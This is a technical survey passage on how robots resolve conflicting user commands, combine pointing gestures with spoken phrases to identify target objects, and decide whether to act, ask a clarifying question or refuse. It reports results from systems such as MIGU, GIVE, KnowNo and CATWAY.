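In the Waymo cases, a person's signal mostly conflicted with a sign, a light or a driving rule. At home or in a hospital, two people entitled to command a robot may want opposite things. For example, one might say "clear the table" while the other, who is still eating, says "leave it".

If two people give conflicting commands and the robot obeys the latest one, it may go back and forth until one of them gives up. Ranking the users avoids this, and it may work in a hospital, where staff already have defined responsibilities. In a shared flat, though, everyone may refuse to rank second. A higher rank also shouldn't let one person cancel another's "stop". If a patient tells MammoBot to stop and the radiographer tells it to continue, it should stop, because its arms are holding the patient.

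Another option is to let the person who assigned a task control it until the task is finished or they hand it over. This resembles the crane rule of one signaller at a time and prevents many accidental interruptions, but it fails if that person leaves the room and the situation changes.

The robot could also follow the more cautious command. This works well for the table, since a plate can stay there for another ten minutes. It doesn't work when both choices carry a risk. If one daughter asks the robot to give her father his tablets and the other says he has already had them, a second dose or a missed one could harm him. The robot can't reliably settle this by comparing the sisters' authority, so someone needs to check the medication record.

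A reasonable default is for the robot to obey "stop" over any conflicting command, leave other decisions to the person who gave it the task, and pause if another user objects to something that would be hard to undo. It should then tell both people about the conflict. If it silently obeys one of them, the other may think it missed the command and repeat it more loudly.

Sometimes the software creates a conflict by mixing up two people's signals. Suppose one person says "bring me that" while looking at a book, and someone beside them is pointing at a vase. If the software combines the words with the nearest pointing finger, the robot will fetch the vase, which neither person asked for. To avoid this, the robot has to match the voice to the right person first, as Yun and colleagues' home robot does, and then use only that person's gaze and gestures to work out what "that" means.

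## Working out what a gesture and a phrase refer to

Once a robot has matched a voice to the speaker's hand, it has to work out which object the person means. The pointing direction and the words both narrow down the candidates. Methods for combining them differ in how often they identify the right object and how easily an engineer can explain a wrong choice.

### Why people don't point straight at things

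People usually point by raising a fingertip until it covers the object from their own viewpoint. The eye, fingertip and object then lie on one line, but the arm seldom points straight at the object. Someone watching from the side can't see that the fingertip covers the object, and tends to extend the line of the arm instead.

In *Perspective determines the production and interpretation of pointing gestures*, Herbort, Krause and Kunde (2020) had 24 women do two tasks in virtual reality. In one, they pointed at a disk on a screen two metres away. In the other, they moved the disk to the spot where a virtual woman seemed to be pointing. They did each task both through the pointer's eyes and from a viewpoint 3.5 metres to her right. To point at a disk at eye height, they raised the arm by about 17 degrees. When they saw an arm at that angle from the side, they placed the disk 34 centimetres too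 high, so they would have misread their own gestures.

A robot's camera usually sees the person from outside too, but the robot can avoid this error by extending a line from the eye through the fingertip. If it extends the line of the arm instead, the error grows with distance, because the two lines cross at the fingertip and spread apart beyond it. With a fingertip 70 centimetres in front of the body, a gap of 34 centimetres at two metres would become about 86 centimetres at four. Human observers partly avoid this growing error because, according to *Perception of pointing gestures in 3D space*, they don't extend the arm in a straight line over distance, and their estimates of the target drift toward the pointer's shoulder height.

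In practice the camera may not track the fingertip well. *LEGS-POMDP* (He, Tellex and Liu, 2026) compared several lines between points on the body as estimates of pointing direction, using a large set of images of people pointing. The line from eye to wrist missed the target by 24.4 degrees on average, the line from elbow to wrist by 20.2, and the line from shoulder to wrist by 17.0. Averaging the three lines cut the error to 14.4 degrees, which is about half a metre at a distance of two metres. The eye line probably did badly because it ended at the wrist, which is usually lower than the fingertip people line up with the object.

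Pointing errors are smaller at a table. In *Evaluating Pointing Gestures for Target Selection in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Sassali and Pieters (2025) had one right-handed person point at ten markers while software extended the line from shoulder to wrist. The average error was about 3 centimetres with the right hand and more than 6 with the left. The size of the error varied by only about half a centimetre, partly because the software averaged several readings. Because most of the error was consistent, a short calibration for each user might remove much of it.

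In the same tests, when the left arm passed in front of the resting right hand, the software misplaced the right wrist and registered "ghost gestures" that nobody had made. The test with four bolts was too easy in some positions because the software always chose the nearest bolt. A gesture that overshot the whole group still counted as correct if the intended bolt was on that side, even when the bolts were only 2 centimetres apart. A robot that passes such a test may fail when there is another object just beyond the group.

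### Rays, cones and probabilities

The simplest program extends a line, called a ray, from the hand and picks the object closest to it. It always gives one answer, even if a second object is almost as close. A program can instead use a cone, which includes every object within a fixed angle of the line, such as the 11 degrees that IntenBot used at first. This allows for careless pointing, but an object at the edge of the cone counts as much as one in the middle, and an object just outside doesn't count at all.

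A probability model scores each object by the angle θ between it and the pointing direction, and the score falls smoothly as θ increases. The usual formula is exp(−θ²/2σ²), where the spread σ is the typical size of a pointing error. An object one spread away from the pointing direction scores 0.61, and an object three spreads away scores 0.01.

Suppose a hand points 1 degree away from cup A and 4 degrees away from cup B.

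| Model | Cup A | Cup B |
|---|---|---|
| Ray | Chosen | Ignored |
| Cone of 11 degrees | Candidate | Candidate |
| Cone of 3 degrees | Candidate | Ignored |
| Probability model with a spread of 3 degrees | 70% | 30% |

The probability model scores cup A at 0.95 and cup B at 0.41, which favours A by 2.3 to 1. It does not rule out B, so other evidence can still change the outcome.

### How MIGU scores the finger and the phrase

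MIGU, the system built by Lu and colleagues, calculates a separate spread of likely finger directions for each point the depth camera sees, assuming the person meant that point.

The calculation starts with human eyesight. From published measurements, Lu and colleagues assume that people misjudge an object's direction by about 2.5 degrees and its distance by about 4 percent. The program works out how far these errors would turn the finger, adds the error of the hand tracker, and compares the expected direction with the observed one. When someone looks and points in nearly the same direction, the part of the spread that comes from eyesight is roughly:

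spread ≈ 2.5° × (distance from eye to object) ÷ (distance from fingertip to object)

The spread is about 3 degrees, or 13 centimetres at the cup, when the cup is 3 metres from the eye and 2.4 metres from the fingertip. It is nearly 7 degrees, but only 3.5 centimetres at the cup, when the cup is on a table 80 centimetres from the eye and 30 from the fingertip. A cone with one fixed angle would therefore be too narrow at the table or too wide across the room.

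The VLM that scores the phrase (GPT-5.6 Sol) also draws a box around each candidate. Another program traces the outline inside the box, and the depth camera supplies the position of each point within it. An object's pointing score is that of its best-fitting point, and MIGU combines the two scores as follows:

belief in an object = (VLM score × pointing score) ÷ (sum of these products for all candidates)

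Using the best-fitting point probably favors large objects. A long table nearly always has some point close to the pointing line, whereas a cup has to be close to the line itself.

### Two cups and one phrase

In the example with two cups, pointing alone favours A by 2.3 to 1. Suppose the person also says "the one for coffee", and the VLM scores B three times as high as A. The combined evidence then favours B by 3 to 2.3, or about 1.3 to 1, which gives a 57 percent belief that the person means B.

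The result is sensitive to both the assumed spread and the strength of the VLM's preference. If the designers had assumed a spread of 2 degrees, pointing would favour A by 6.5 to 1, and the combined belief would be 68 percent for A. The preferred cup switches from A to B when the spread rises above about 2.6 degrees. With the original spread, A would still lead with 53 percent if the VLM favoured B by only 2 to 1.

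Lu and colleagues don't calibrate the VLM's confidence scores, because that would take a huge set of examples. The 57 percent is useful for ranking the cups, but it doesn't mean the robot would be right in 57 out of 100 similar cases. The lack of calibration matters much more if one cup holds cleaning fluid than if both hold coffee.

### When the two cues aren't independent

Multiplying the scores is justified only if the two cues are independent once the target is fixed. If the person means cup B, the error in their pointing must not depend on what they say or on how the VLM interprets their words. Lu and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, but it can fail when people behave normally.

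People adjust their gestures to their words. Someone who says "the blue mug with the chipped handle" can wave vaguely toward the shelf, while someone who says only "that" has to point carefully. He et al. make the same independence assumption and acknowledge that this ignores the link between pointing and words like "that". A better model might use a narrow spread of pointing directions for "that" and a wider one for a full description.

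The program may also count the gesture twice. If the image given to the VLM shows the pointing hand, the VLM may raise its scores for objects near the line of the finger, and MIGU then multiplies those scores by the pointing score. In the example, this would change the result from a belief of 57 percent for B to a belief of 64 percent for A.

Both cues can also fail at once. If a jug hides most of a cup from the camera, the VLM may leave the cup off its list of candidates. MIGU scores only the listed candidates, so it can't select the cup even if the person points at it accurately.

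One alternative is to train a neural network on both cues together. In *GVT3D* (Shah, Weerakoon and colleagues, 2026), the gesture, the words and the scene influence each other before any of them produces a score. The robot succeeded in 70 percent of 30 unfamiliar real scenes, compared with 56 percent for an earlier system that scored the gesture separately, a difference of only about four scenes. Joint training may explain only part of the improvement, because GVT3D also learns the pointing direction from the joints of both arms, whereas the earlier system drew a straight line from shoulder to fingertip.

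People often refer to objects without clearly pointing at them. *PoseRefer* (Deichler, 2026) used recordings of pairs of people talking in virtual rooms with 42 to 61 objects each. About 45 percent of their references to objects lacked clear pointing. Software found the right object 18.8 percent of the time from body direction, 25.0 percent from words, and 31.9 percent from both. Accuracy was low partly because the software used a small language model and ignored details such as colour.

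Deichler's system learned one weight for body direction and applied it to every reference. That weight varied with the system's design, from 84 percent when the text part had no information about object categories to 22 percent when it did. When nobody was gesturing, adding body direction lowered accuracy from 26.5 to 25.4 percent. A robot should therefore check whether someone is pointing before giving body direction any weight, as MIGU does.

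### What MIGU achieved in 100 scenes

Lu and colleagues collected 100 real scenes, each with an instruction, a pointing gesture and a known target between 20 centimetres and three metres away. Some scenes had ambiguous words, some had an ambiguous gesture, and some had both. They then removed or replaced parts of MIGU to see how much each contributed.

| Version | Correct target |
|---|---|
| Full MIGU | 83% |
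| VLM chooses among numbered marks on the image | 77% |
| Pointing scored by distance from a ray | 76% |
| Separate object detector draws the boxes | 60% |
| Pointing only, without language and scene meaning | 51% |
| Language and scene meaning only, without geometry | 46% |
| VLM chooses squares on an image grid | 40% |

The gesture or the phrase alone identified the target in only about half the scenes, partly because the researchers had chosen scenes that needed both. The version with the image grid did worse than pointing alone, even though it also used MIGU's pointing model. Poor VLM scores can be worse than none, because a score near zero for the right object outweighs even a perfect gesture.

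Lu and colleagues also tested VLMs that had to locate the target without a separate pointing model. These were less accurate than MIGU and had the most trouble when the gesture was geometrically ambiguous.

The detailed pointing model was right in only seven more scenes than the simple distance from a ray, but it made a bigger difference to the probabilities. On a geometric average, which heavily penalises confident mistakes, MIGU gave the correct target a probability of about 31 percent, compared with 5 percent for the ray version. A robot that uses these probabilities to decide whether to ask a question needs them to be reasonable.

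With 100 scenes, the true accuracy on similar requests could plausibly be from 75 to 89 percent. Even 89 percent would mean one wrong target in nine, while the limit in the earlier severity table is one wrong drink in 70. Everyday requests should be easier than these deliberately ambiguous ones. In 12 of the 17 scenes that MIGU got wrong, the correct target had the second-highest belief, so one good question could have corrected most of the errors.

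### Searching for an object out of view

MIGU considers only what is in its camera's current view. If the cup might be around a corner, the robot has to go and look. LEGS-POMDP (He et al.) models this search as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical model for choosing actions when part of the situation is hidden.

The program divides the floor into a grid and keeps a probability for each place where the target could be. It updates these probabilities by multiplication, much as in MIGU, using the words, the gesture and each new camera view. The robot can move, look again or declare that it has found the target. Before each action, a planner simulates many possible sequences and chooses the most promising one. A correct find earns a reward and each step carries a small penalty, which encourages the robot to keep looking while the target's location is uncertain,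 but not to search forever.

In simulation, the robot found the right object 48 percent of the time with no instruction, 62 percent with a gesture, 71 percent with words and 89 percent with both. It did much worse with misleading instructions than with none, succeeding 17 percent of the time with a wrong gesture, 9 percent with wrong words and 2 percent with conflicting cues. He and colleagues also demonstrated a search on a real four-legged robot, but they didn't measure how often it succeeded.

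Conflicting cues are a general problem for methods that multiply the probabilities from speech and pointing. Suppose the words give 80 percent to a red cup, 2 percent to a blue cup and 18 percent to a bowl, while the pointing finger gives them 2, 80 and 18 percent. The products are about 0.016, 0.016 and 0.032. After rescaling, the bowl has a probability of about 50 percent, although it was not the most likely object under either cue.

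Rescaling also hides how badly the cues disagree. The three products add up to only 0.064, but would add up to 0.67 if the pointing gesture had produced the same percentages as the words. Designers could check this total before rescaling and treat a low value as a sign that one of the cues is wrong.

### Letting a VLM read the gesture

A VLM can also name or outline an object directly from an image of a hand pointing at it. *Beyond Language* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on images taken from the pointer's viewpoint, as smart glasses would capture them. On real photographs, the best off-the-shelf model drew a sufficiently accurate box around the target 70 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people.

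Choi, Miles and colleagues (2026), in *Do You See What I Am Pointing At?*, give an example in which someone points at two black pots and leading models answer that the pots have different colours. They suggest that the models' training data contained few gestures and that the models have no dedicated way to represent where a hand is pointing. When they trained a model with the positions of 21 hand joints as an extra input, it correctly answered 68.1 percent of multiple-choice questions about pointed-at objects, 5.4 percentage points more than the best earlier model.

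Training on pointing images can bring a model close to human accuracy. In *Spatial Latent Reasoning for Embodied Reference Understanding*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained a small VLM that scored 87.8 percent on a standard test set, compared with 90.9 percent for people. But it scored only 45.8 percent among similar-looking objects. People have most reason to point in these cases, because "the cup" doesn't help when there are five identical cups. Some of the errors may be badly drawn boxes around the right object, since an answer counts as correct only if its box overlaps the true one by at least half.

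These results may also be better than a robot could achieve, because the images show the scene from the position of the person pointing. In Herbort and colleagues' experiment, people read gestures correctly from that position but misread them from the side.

### Drawing the ray for a VLA

GIVE, which draws a pointing ray on the camera image for a VLA, makes the ray by extending the line of the index finger by a fixed factor. Once the hand has been still for a second, a VLM writes the accompanying text. The text says "the target object" instead of naming the object, because the VLM sometimes names the wrong one and a name can't distinguish between identical objects, such as two peaches.

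Liu and colleagues, who developed GIVE, trained the VLA on 270 demonstrations. In the test, a person pointed at a peach, a mango or a carrot, then held out an open palm to receive it. Each version of the system had 30 trials.

| What the VLA received | Identified the target | Grasped it | Completed the handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gesture aids | 46.7% | 6.7% | 0% |
| Hand joints drawn on the image | 56.7% | 30.0% | 3.3% |
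| Hand joints and ray | 70.0% | 60.0% | 20.0% |
| Hand joints, ray and text (GIVE) | 86.7% | 80.0% | 80.0% |

A random choice among three objects would be right a third of the time, so the VLA without gesture aids did little better than chance. Handovers rose from 0 to 80 percent with the aids, but without them the robot grasped the right object in only two trials, so it had only two chances to hand it over.

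The text seems to have helped most at the handover. With the joints and the ray but no text, the robot grasped the right object 18 times and delivered it six times. With the text, it delivered all 24 objects it grasped. The text describes whether the hand is pointing or waiting to receive something, which helps the robot avoid offering the object too early.

GIVE also identified the target in 14 of 20 trials with two people who weren't in the training data, compared with one of 20 without the aids. It sometimes failed when the hand was very far from the objects. The ray has no depth, so it can cross several objects in the image that are at different distances from the camera. MIGU avoids this problem by measuring the positions of the finger and the objects in three dimensions.

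GIVE's 86.7 percent and MIGU's 83 percent are not comparable, because GIVE was tested on choosing among three known objects and MIGU on 100 varied scenes.

### What is lost without an explicit belief

People can see GIVE's ray on the image and read the text, but the VLA does not list candidates, and it may ignore the ray.

Yanagida and colleagues measured how much a VLA relies on such marks. In their system, DeicticVLA, the user clicks on an object on a tablet, which removes pointing errors, and the software marks the object for the VLA. In simulated tasks with familiar layouts, the best version succeeded about 97 percent of the time with words and marks, and about 71 percent with the marks removed, because the arrangement of the objects often showed which one to move.

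A correct mark on the screen doesn't guarantee that the arm will go to the marked object. In a new layout with eight identical bowls, marks raised success by 16 points in the best version and by about 3 points or less in the other three, which more often picked the wrong bowl even though the mark was on the right one. Marks helped much more in a test with a real arm and unfamiliar kinds of stuffed toys, where the robot succeeded in all 12 trials with marks and in two of 12 with words alone.

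Training a model to represent the pointing direction internally doesn't solve this problem. In Li, Zhong and colleagues' model, a small extra program reads the direction from the model's internal numbers during training, but the finished system doesn't use that program. Developers could switch it back on and see a plausible direction, but the model might still have chosen the object for another reason.

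An explicit belief makes mistakes easier to trace. Suppose the robot brings cup B when the person wanted cup A. MIGU's records could show a 70 percent probability for A based on the pointing gesture and a 75 percent probability for B based on the phrase, so an engineer would start by checking how the VLM interpreted the phrase. With a VLA, the engineer would have to repeat the scene with different words and gestures to find the cause.

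The belief also shows how close the decision was. If cup B has a probability of 57 percent and cup A has 43, the robot has good reason to check. A VLA might reach for B in much the same way whether A was almost as likely or completely implausible, so a person watching the arm couldn't tell the difference.

Designers could combine the two approaches by having a program like MIGU choose the target and a VLA carry out the movement. Because the VLA might ignore the mark, a separate check should confirm that the gripper is at the chosen object before it closes.

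## Deciding whether to act or ask first

A robot that is 57 percent sure which cup someone wants can either reach for it or ask. Asking takes time and attention, but acting risks a mistake. Decision theorists compare such options by expected value, the average result an option would give over many similar cases. *Value of Information* (2026) applies this to AI agents. It says an agent should ask its best question if the expected improvement in its decision outweighs the burden of asking, and otherwise act. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) proposes that people decide similarly, asking when their best guess could turn out much worse than the choice they would make with full information.

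### MIGU's rule

Lu and colleagues built this comparison into MIGU. The value of acting now is the probability of the most likely target multiplied by the reward for a success. The value of asking is the average value of acting after each possible answer, minus the cost of the question. The robot asks if:

value after the answer − cost of asking > value of acting now

The robot can ask only one yes-or-no question, and it acts as soon as it has the answer. The question is about an attribute from a fixed list that includes colour, size, shape and relative position. The VLM classifies the candidates by each attribute, and the program considers every attribute that only some of them have, unless the person has already mentioned it.

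The program keeps the smallest group of leading candidates whose probabilities add up to at least 90 percent. In the bottle case, it kept the two bottles at 0.54 and 0.41, rescaled to 0.57 and 0.43. If a success is worth 1, acting now is worth 0.57. A question that separates the bottles raises the value to 1, because Lu and colleagues assume that people always answer truthfully. The robot therefore asks if the penalty for asking is less than 0.43. For example, if a successful delivery is worth a minute of someone's time, the question can take up to 26 seconds.

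When a robot has three candidates with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, no single yes-or-no question is sure to identify the right one. Asking about the 0.5 candidate raises the chance of success to 0.8, because the robot picks the 0.3 candidate after a "no". Asking about the 0.3 candidate also raises it to 0.8, although the answer provides 0.88 bits of information instead of 1. The most informative question is therefore not always the most useful one. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) found that an assistant that chose questions by their expected benefit to the task did better, with fewer questions, than one that chose them by information gain.

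### When a mistake does harm

MIGU's rule counts a wrong delivery as worth nothing, but some mistakes are much worse than that. Let H be the harm of a wrong act, measured in successes, so that H = 10 means one mistake cancels the benefit of ten successful deliveries. If the leading candidate has probability p, acting is worth p − (1 − p)H. Asking is worth 1 − c, where c is the cost of a question that settles the matter. The robot should ask when:

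c < (1 − p)(1 + H)

If the robot's beliefs are 0.95 and 0.05, it should ask when the penalty for asking is below 0.05(1 + H). The table shows the highest penalty at which asking is still worthwhile, again measured in successes.

| Chance that the leading candidate is wrong | H = 0 | H = 10 | H = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43% | 0.43 | 4.7 | 430 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.55 | 50 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.011 | 1 |

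MIGU can't ask a question when the leading candidate has at least 90 percent of the belief, however great the harm. If the beliefs are 0.95 and 0.05, for example, the program drops the second candidate and rescales the first to 1. No attribute can then divide the candidates, so the robot acts. Adding H to the rule wouldn't help, because the program would multiply it by a probability of zero. Even if the beliefs were well calibrated, the robot could be wrong in up to one in ten of these cases, while the limit in the earlier severity table is one wrong medicine in 730,000. A safer program would drop a candidate only if its probability multiplied by the harm of ignoring it was small.

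The most likely interpretation of a command isn't always the best one to act on, because some mistakes do more harm than others. Suppose a robot estimates a 60 percent chance that a raised palm means "move up" and a 40 percent chance that it means "stop". If moving when the person meant "stop" does 100 units of harm and stopping unnecessarily does one, the expected harm is 40 units for moving and 0.6 for stopping, so the robot should stop and then ask what the person meant.

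### When the answer is wrong

People sometimes mishear a question or say "yes" out of habit. Suppose they answer wrongly 5 percent of the time, and the robot assigns a probability of 95 percent to the left bottle and 5 percent to the right. It asks, "The left one?" A "yes" raises the probability of the left bottle to 99.7 percent, while a "no" lowers it to 50 percent, because a wrong answer is as likely as a wrong first guess.

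If the robot has to act after one answer, as MIGU does, it makes as many mistakes as it would without asking. If it can ask again or wait after a "no", it acts on the first answer about 90 percent of the time, and only about one in 360 of those actions is wrong. For dangerous commands, the robot should therefore be able to hold off when an answer contradicts its belief.

*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) accounts for unreliable answers when comparing the costs of acting and asking. In its simulation, a robot arm fails at a task and has to find out why before it tries again. The right repair costs 1, a wrong repair adds 10, and a question costs 3. A scripted person gives the right cause 80 percent of the time, an unhelpful reply 15 percent of the time and the wrong cause 5 percent of the time. If the robot's own diagnosis is right 40 percent of the time, the expected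 cost is 7.0 for acting and 5.4 for asking, so it should ask. At 80 percent, the costs are 3.0 and 4.8, so it should act. The two costs are equal at about 59 percent. That threshold rises to 82 percent if a question costs 1, and if a question costs 10, the robot should never ask.

The robot also has to understand the answer. When the scripted person named the cause using the wording in the model's list, the model Qwen2.5-VL chose the right cause 79 percent of the time. This fell to 54 percent when the person described the cause more naturally, as in "it kept sliding right out of the fingers". Two of the four models tested still did well with natural descriptions.

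Sometimes the robot can get the information it needs without interrupting anyone. When the arm dropped an object, software could identify the cause 99 percent of the time from force measurements at the wrist and gripper, but only about 55 percent from camera images, partly because the simulation's images don't show weight or friction. Other sensors can also provide missing information. For example, a robot that can't tell two bottles apart could move its camera closer to read the labels before asking a person.

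### What questions added in MIGU's robot trials

Lu and colleagues tested MIGU on a wheeled humanoid with eight tasks, each repeated three times. The robot produced a successful plan in 20 of 24 runs (83.3 percent) without questions and in 22 of 24 (91.7 percent) with them.

If questions made no difference and the runs were independent, a gap of at least two runs would appear by chance about two-thirds of the time, so the trials are very weak evidence about how much questions help. They are much better evidence for combining words with pointing, since the robot succeeded in only 11 runs with the words and scene alone and in 10 with pointing alone. The comparison between asking and not asking also leaves out the burden that questions place on the person, although MIGU's rule depends on it.

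### KnowNo and conformal prediction

MIGU's rule needs reliable probabilities, but the VLM's scores are uncalibrated. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, works even with badly calibrated scores. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) used it in a system called KnowNo, which influenced much of the later research on when robots should ask.

A language model proposes up to four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which step is right, and the program records the probability the model gives each option.

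To set the threshold, developers collect past cases in which they know the right option. Suppose they have 400 cases and want the robot to be right at least 85 percent of the time. They rank the cases by the probability the model gave to the right option, from highest to lowest, and use the 341st value as the threshold (341 is 85 percent of 401, rounded up). Ren and colleagues set the threshold slightly lower to be 99 percent confident that the guarantee held for the particular 400 cases they had collected.

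Say the threshold is 0.2, and someone asks the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. If the model gives the plastic bowl a probability of 0.6 and the metal bowl 0.3, both are above the threshold, so the robot asks which one. If the probabilities are 0.85 and 0.1, only the plastic bowl is above the threshold, so the robot acts.

The method works because the right option should fall below the threshold about as rarely in new cases as it did in the old ones. The model's probabilities don't have to be accurate. GPT-3.5 was biased toward options D and E, but KnowNo still met its target by having the robot ask for help in 86 percent of cases, compared with 67 percent when it used a better model.

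On real robots, KnowNo needed a lot of help. In one test, an arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, with a target success rate of 75 percent. It succeeded in 74 percent of trials, but it asked for help at 58 percent of steps and at least once in 92 percent of trials. Without help, it succeeded in 38 percent.

Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with a simpler method that selects the most likely options until their probabilities add up to a chosen total, much as MIGU does with a total of 90 percent. Because the probabilities may be wrong, a 90 percent total doesn't guarantee that the group will include the right option 90 percent of the time. In the food-sorting test, the simpler method needed help at 72 percent of steps to match KnowNo's planning accuracy.

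### What the guarantee covers

KnowNo guarantees only an average success rate across all requests. A robot could be right 95 percent of the time with cups and 50 percent of the time with medicines and still meet a target of 85 percent if four in five requests were for cups. The guarantee also counts every mistake equally, whether the robot puts a metal bowl in the microwave or chooses the wrong apple.

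The method needs a huge number of past cases to establish very low error rates. With 400 cases, it can't guarantee an error rate below 1 in 401 unless the robot asks every time. Guaranteeing the 1 in 730,000 error rate for medicines would take about 730,000 cases. The 3/n rule has a similar problem. Ren and colleagues needed about an hour and a half to label 400 simple cases, so labelling 730,000 at that rate would take more than 2,700 hours.

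The guarantee also holds only if new cases come from the same mix of people, rooms and requests as the old ones. Suppose the developers collected the old cases from residents who usually name objects. A visitor who says "that one" gives the model less information, so the right option might fall below the threshold in 40 percent of cases instead of 15. The robot wouldn't necessarily ask more often, because a wrong option could be the only one above the threshold. The calculation wouldn't reveal the problem. Ren and colleagues suggest collecting cases in the user's own home, which would help with the room but not with a new visitor.

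The guarantee also requires that the robot carries out its plan correctly and that the person answers correctly. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (2026) criticises KnowNo for assuming correct answers, because this ignores the problem of finding questions that people can answer easily.

### Successors to KnowNo

Several later systems keep the conformal method but change what it covers. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the language model for use with conformal prediction. It calibrates on whole missions and scores each by the model's worst step, because one bad step can cause later steps to fail.

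In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) dropped the assumption that the robot can carry out any plan. Their software generates several possible movements, predicts their results and describes each result in words. A VLM then picks the description that fits the instruction, or "none of the above". If only one movement passes the conformal threshold, the robot carries it out. If several pass, it asks what the person wants. If only "none of the above" passes, it asks someone to take over and learns from the correction. The researchers report a 30 percent improvement in ambiguous situations over methods that use the VLM's uncalibrated choice.

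Whether a robot doesn't understand a command or can't carry it out matters to the person answering its question. If the robot can't fit a block into a hole, asking which hole the person meant won't help.

*DROM* (2026) describes a robot that tries to resolve uncertainty itself before turning to a person. It compares each spoken request with its available skills and forms a conformal set of the skills that pass a threshold, which shows how clear the match is. If the set contains exactly one skill, the robot uses it. If it contains none or several, a language model examines the request. In a test with 900 requests, all 100 that were outside the robot's abilities correctly produced an empty set.

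### Execute, ask or refuse

A robot should refuse some instructions. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) describes software that estimates the probability that an instruction is clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe. The software then uses a table of penalties, which the robot's operator can change, to choose whether to execute the instruction, ask about it or refuse it.

| | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
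|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The software picks the action with the lowest expected penalty. If an instruction can only be clear or unsafe, the robot executes it when the probability of "clear" is above 94.7 percent, refuses when the probability of "unsafe" is above 60 percent, and asks in between. If the operator raises the penalty for executing an unsafe instruction from 20 to 100, the robot needs to be about 99 percent sure before it acts. The refusal threshold stays at 60 percent, so the robot asks more questions without refusing more instructions.

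Derner fitted the CATWAY software on 432 household instructions, then tested it unchanged on other household instructions, a factory cell, a delivery robot and a smart home. The tests used written instructions and scene descriptions, with three small language models, each with and without a short reasoning step. CATWAY executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions in any of these six setups, though the true rate of unsafe execution in each could still be about 2 percent. Just prompting the models to choose an action led to only one unsafe execution in the same tests, so it is uncertain how much safety CATWAY adds.

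Because it was more cautious, CATWAY executed 72 percent of the clear instructions on the household test, compared with 92 percent for the simple prompt. It asked about 29 percent of all instructions, while the simple prompt asked about 23 percent. CATWAY still had the lower average penalty, because the scoring penalises acting on unclear instructions much more heavily than asking about clear ones.

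Derner notes that a conformal guarantee no longer holds in a new setting. Even so, a conformal rule did about as well as CATWAY in the factory and delivery tests, and slightly better in the smart home. A method can still work without its guarantee, but developers have to test it to find out.

CATWAY gets its probabilities by prompting the model to classify each instruction ten times and to rate the instruction's ambiguity, feasibility and risk. The ratings are needed because the ten classifications were unanimous for 74 to 98 percent of instructions, depending on the setup, and unanimity is little help in judging how certain the model is. The software still has to leave some probability for the other classifications, and because "unsafe" has a weight of 18, even a small remainder can make it ask a question instead of acting. In two of the six setups, a version that used only the ten classifications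 never executed a clear instruction.

### Noticing that a request is ambiguous

In Pathak and Krishna's study, the simpler method of asking the model how sure it is produced nearly useless answers. When asked about dropped objects, Qwen2.5-VL gave a confidence of 50 every time. Cosmos-Reason2 gave 100 every time, even when its answer was "cannot be determined". Qwen2.5-VL chose that answer 100 percent of the time when it was the last option listed, but 3 to 6 percent of the time when it was moved to the start.

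The models also didn't adjust how often they asked to match the penalty for asking. Qwen2.5-VL asked every time, whether the penalty was 1 or 10, and a version of Llama asked 19 to 29 percent of the time. These were small open models, and stronger ones may do better. But a developer can avoid the problem by measuring how often the model is right and having ordinary software apply the rule.

*CLUE* (Abrini and Chetouani, 2026) detects ambiguous instructions from a VLM's attention, which is the weight the model gives to each part of an image as it processes an instruction. If there are two apples in the image, the instruction to detect "the apple" produces two peaks of attention, while "the red apple" produces only one. CLUE turns the attention into a map of 32 by 32 squares, and a small neural network classifies the instruction as ambiguous or unambiguous based on the map. Engineers can also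 use the map to see which objects the model is confusing.

The researchers trained CLUE on about 4,000 pairs of images and instructions, many of them simulated. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false detections and is 1 when perfect, was 0.846 on data similar to the training set and 0.765 on real photographs. Half of the instructions for the photographs were ambiguous. CLUE detected 87 percent of these but also flagged about 41 percent of the clear ones. If only one in ten requests at home were ambiguous, about four out of five of its questions would be unnecessary.

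Another version, trained to answer in words, scored 0.836 on the photographs, but its attention maps were too noisy to interpret. Designers may therefore have to choose between better detection and a better explanation. Without special training, two general-purpose Gemma 3 models did no better than chance on the photographs, and the smaller one labeled every instruction ambiguous.

Training on conversations can also teach a model to ask for clarification when the instruction is already clear. Abrini and Chetouani point out that a widely used set of robot dialogues has this effect because every example contains at least one clarifying question.

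Other models ask too few questions. Bekris, Glytsos and colleagues (2026) argue in *CLARA* that VLMs tend to overestimate how well they understand vague requests such as "clean the room". Their system asks where things should go until it judges that it has enough information, then produces a picture of the planned result. Six people compared it with Google's Gemini 2.0, which made a picture straight from the vague request. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave CLARA 2.90 and Gemini 1.40 for matching their intention.

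The comparison shows that the missing details matter, but it doesn't show whether CLARA can correctly identify which requests need clarification. Gemini worked in a single step with no chance to ask questions, and all the test requests were vague. The work dates from early 2025, so it is also weak evidence about current models. A score of 2.90 is only middling, which suggests that even a system with the right details can produce the wrong result.

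### Do software agents ask?

Language-model agents that write software face the same choice when a client leaves out a requirement, and asking can help them a great deal. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents 100 tasks created from real jobs on the freelance platform Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The agent gets an incomplete request and can question a simulated client before writing code.

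| | Cannot ask | Can ask | Gets all requirements at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

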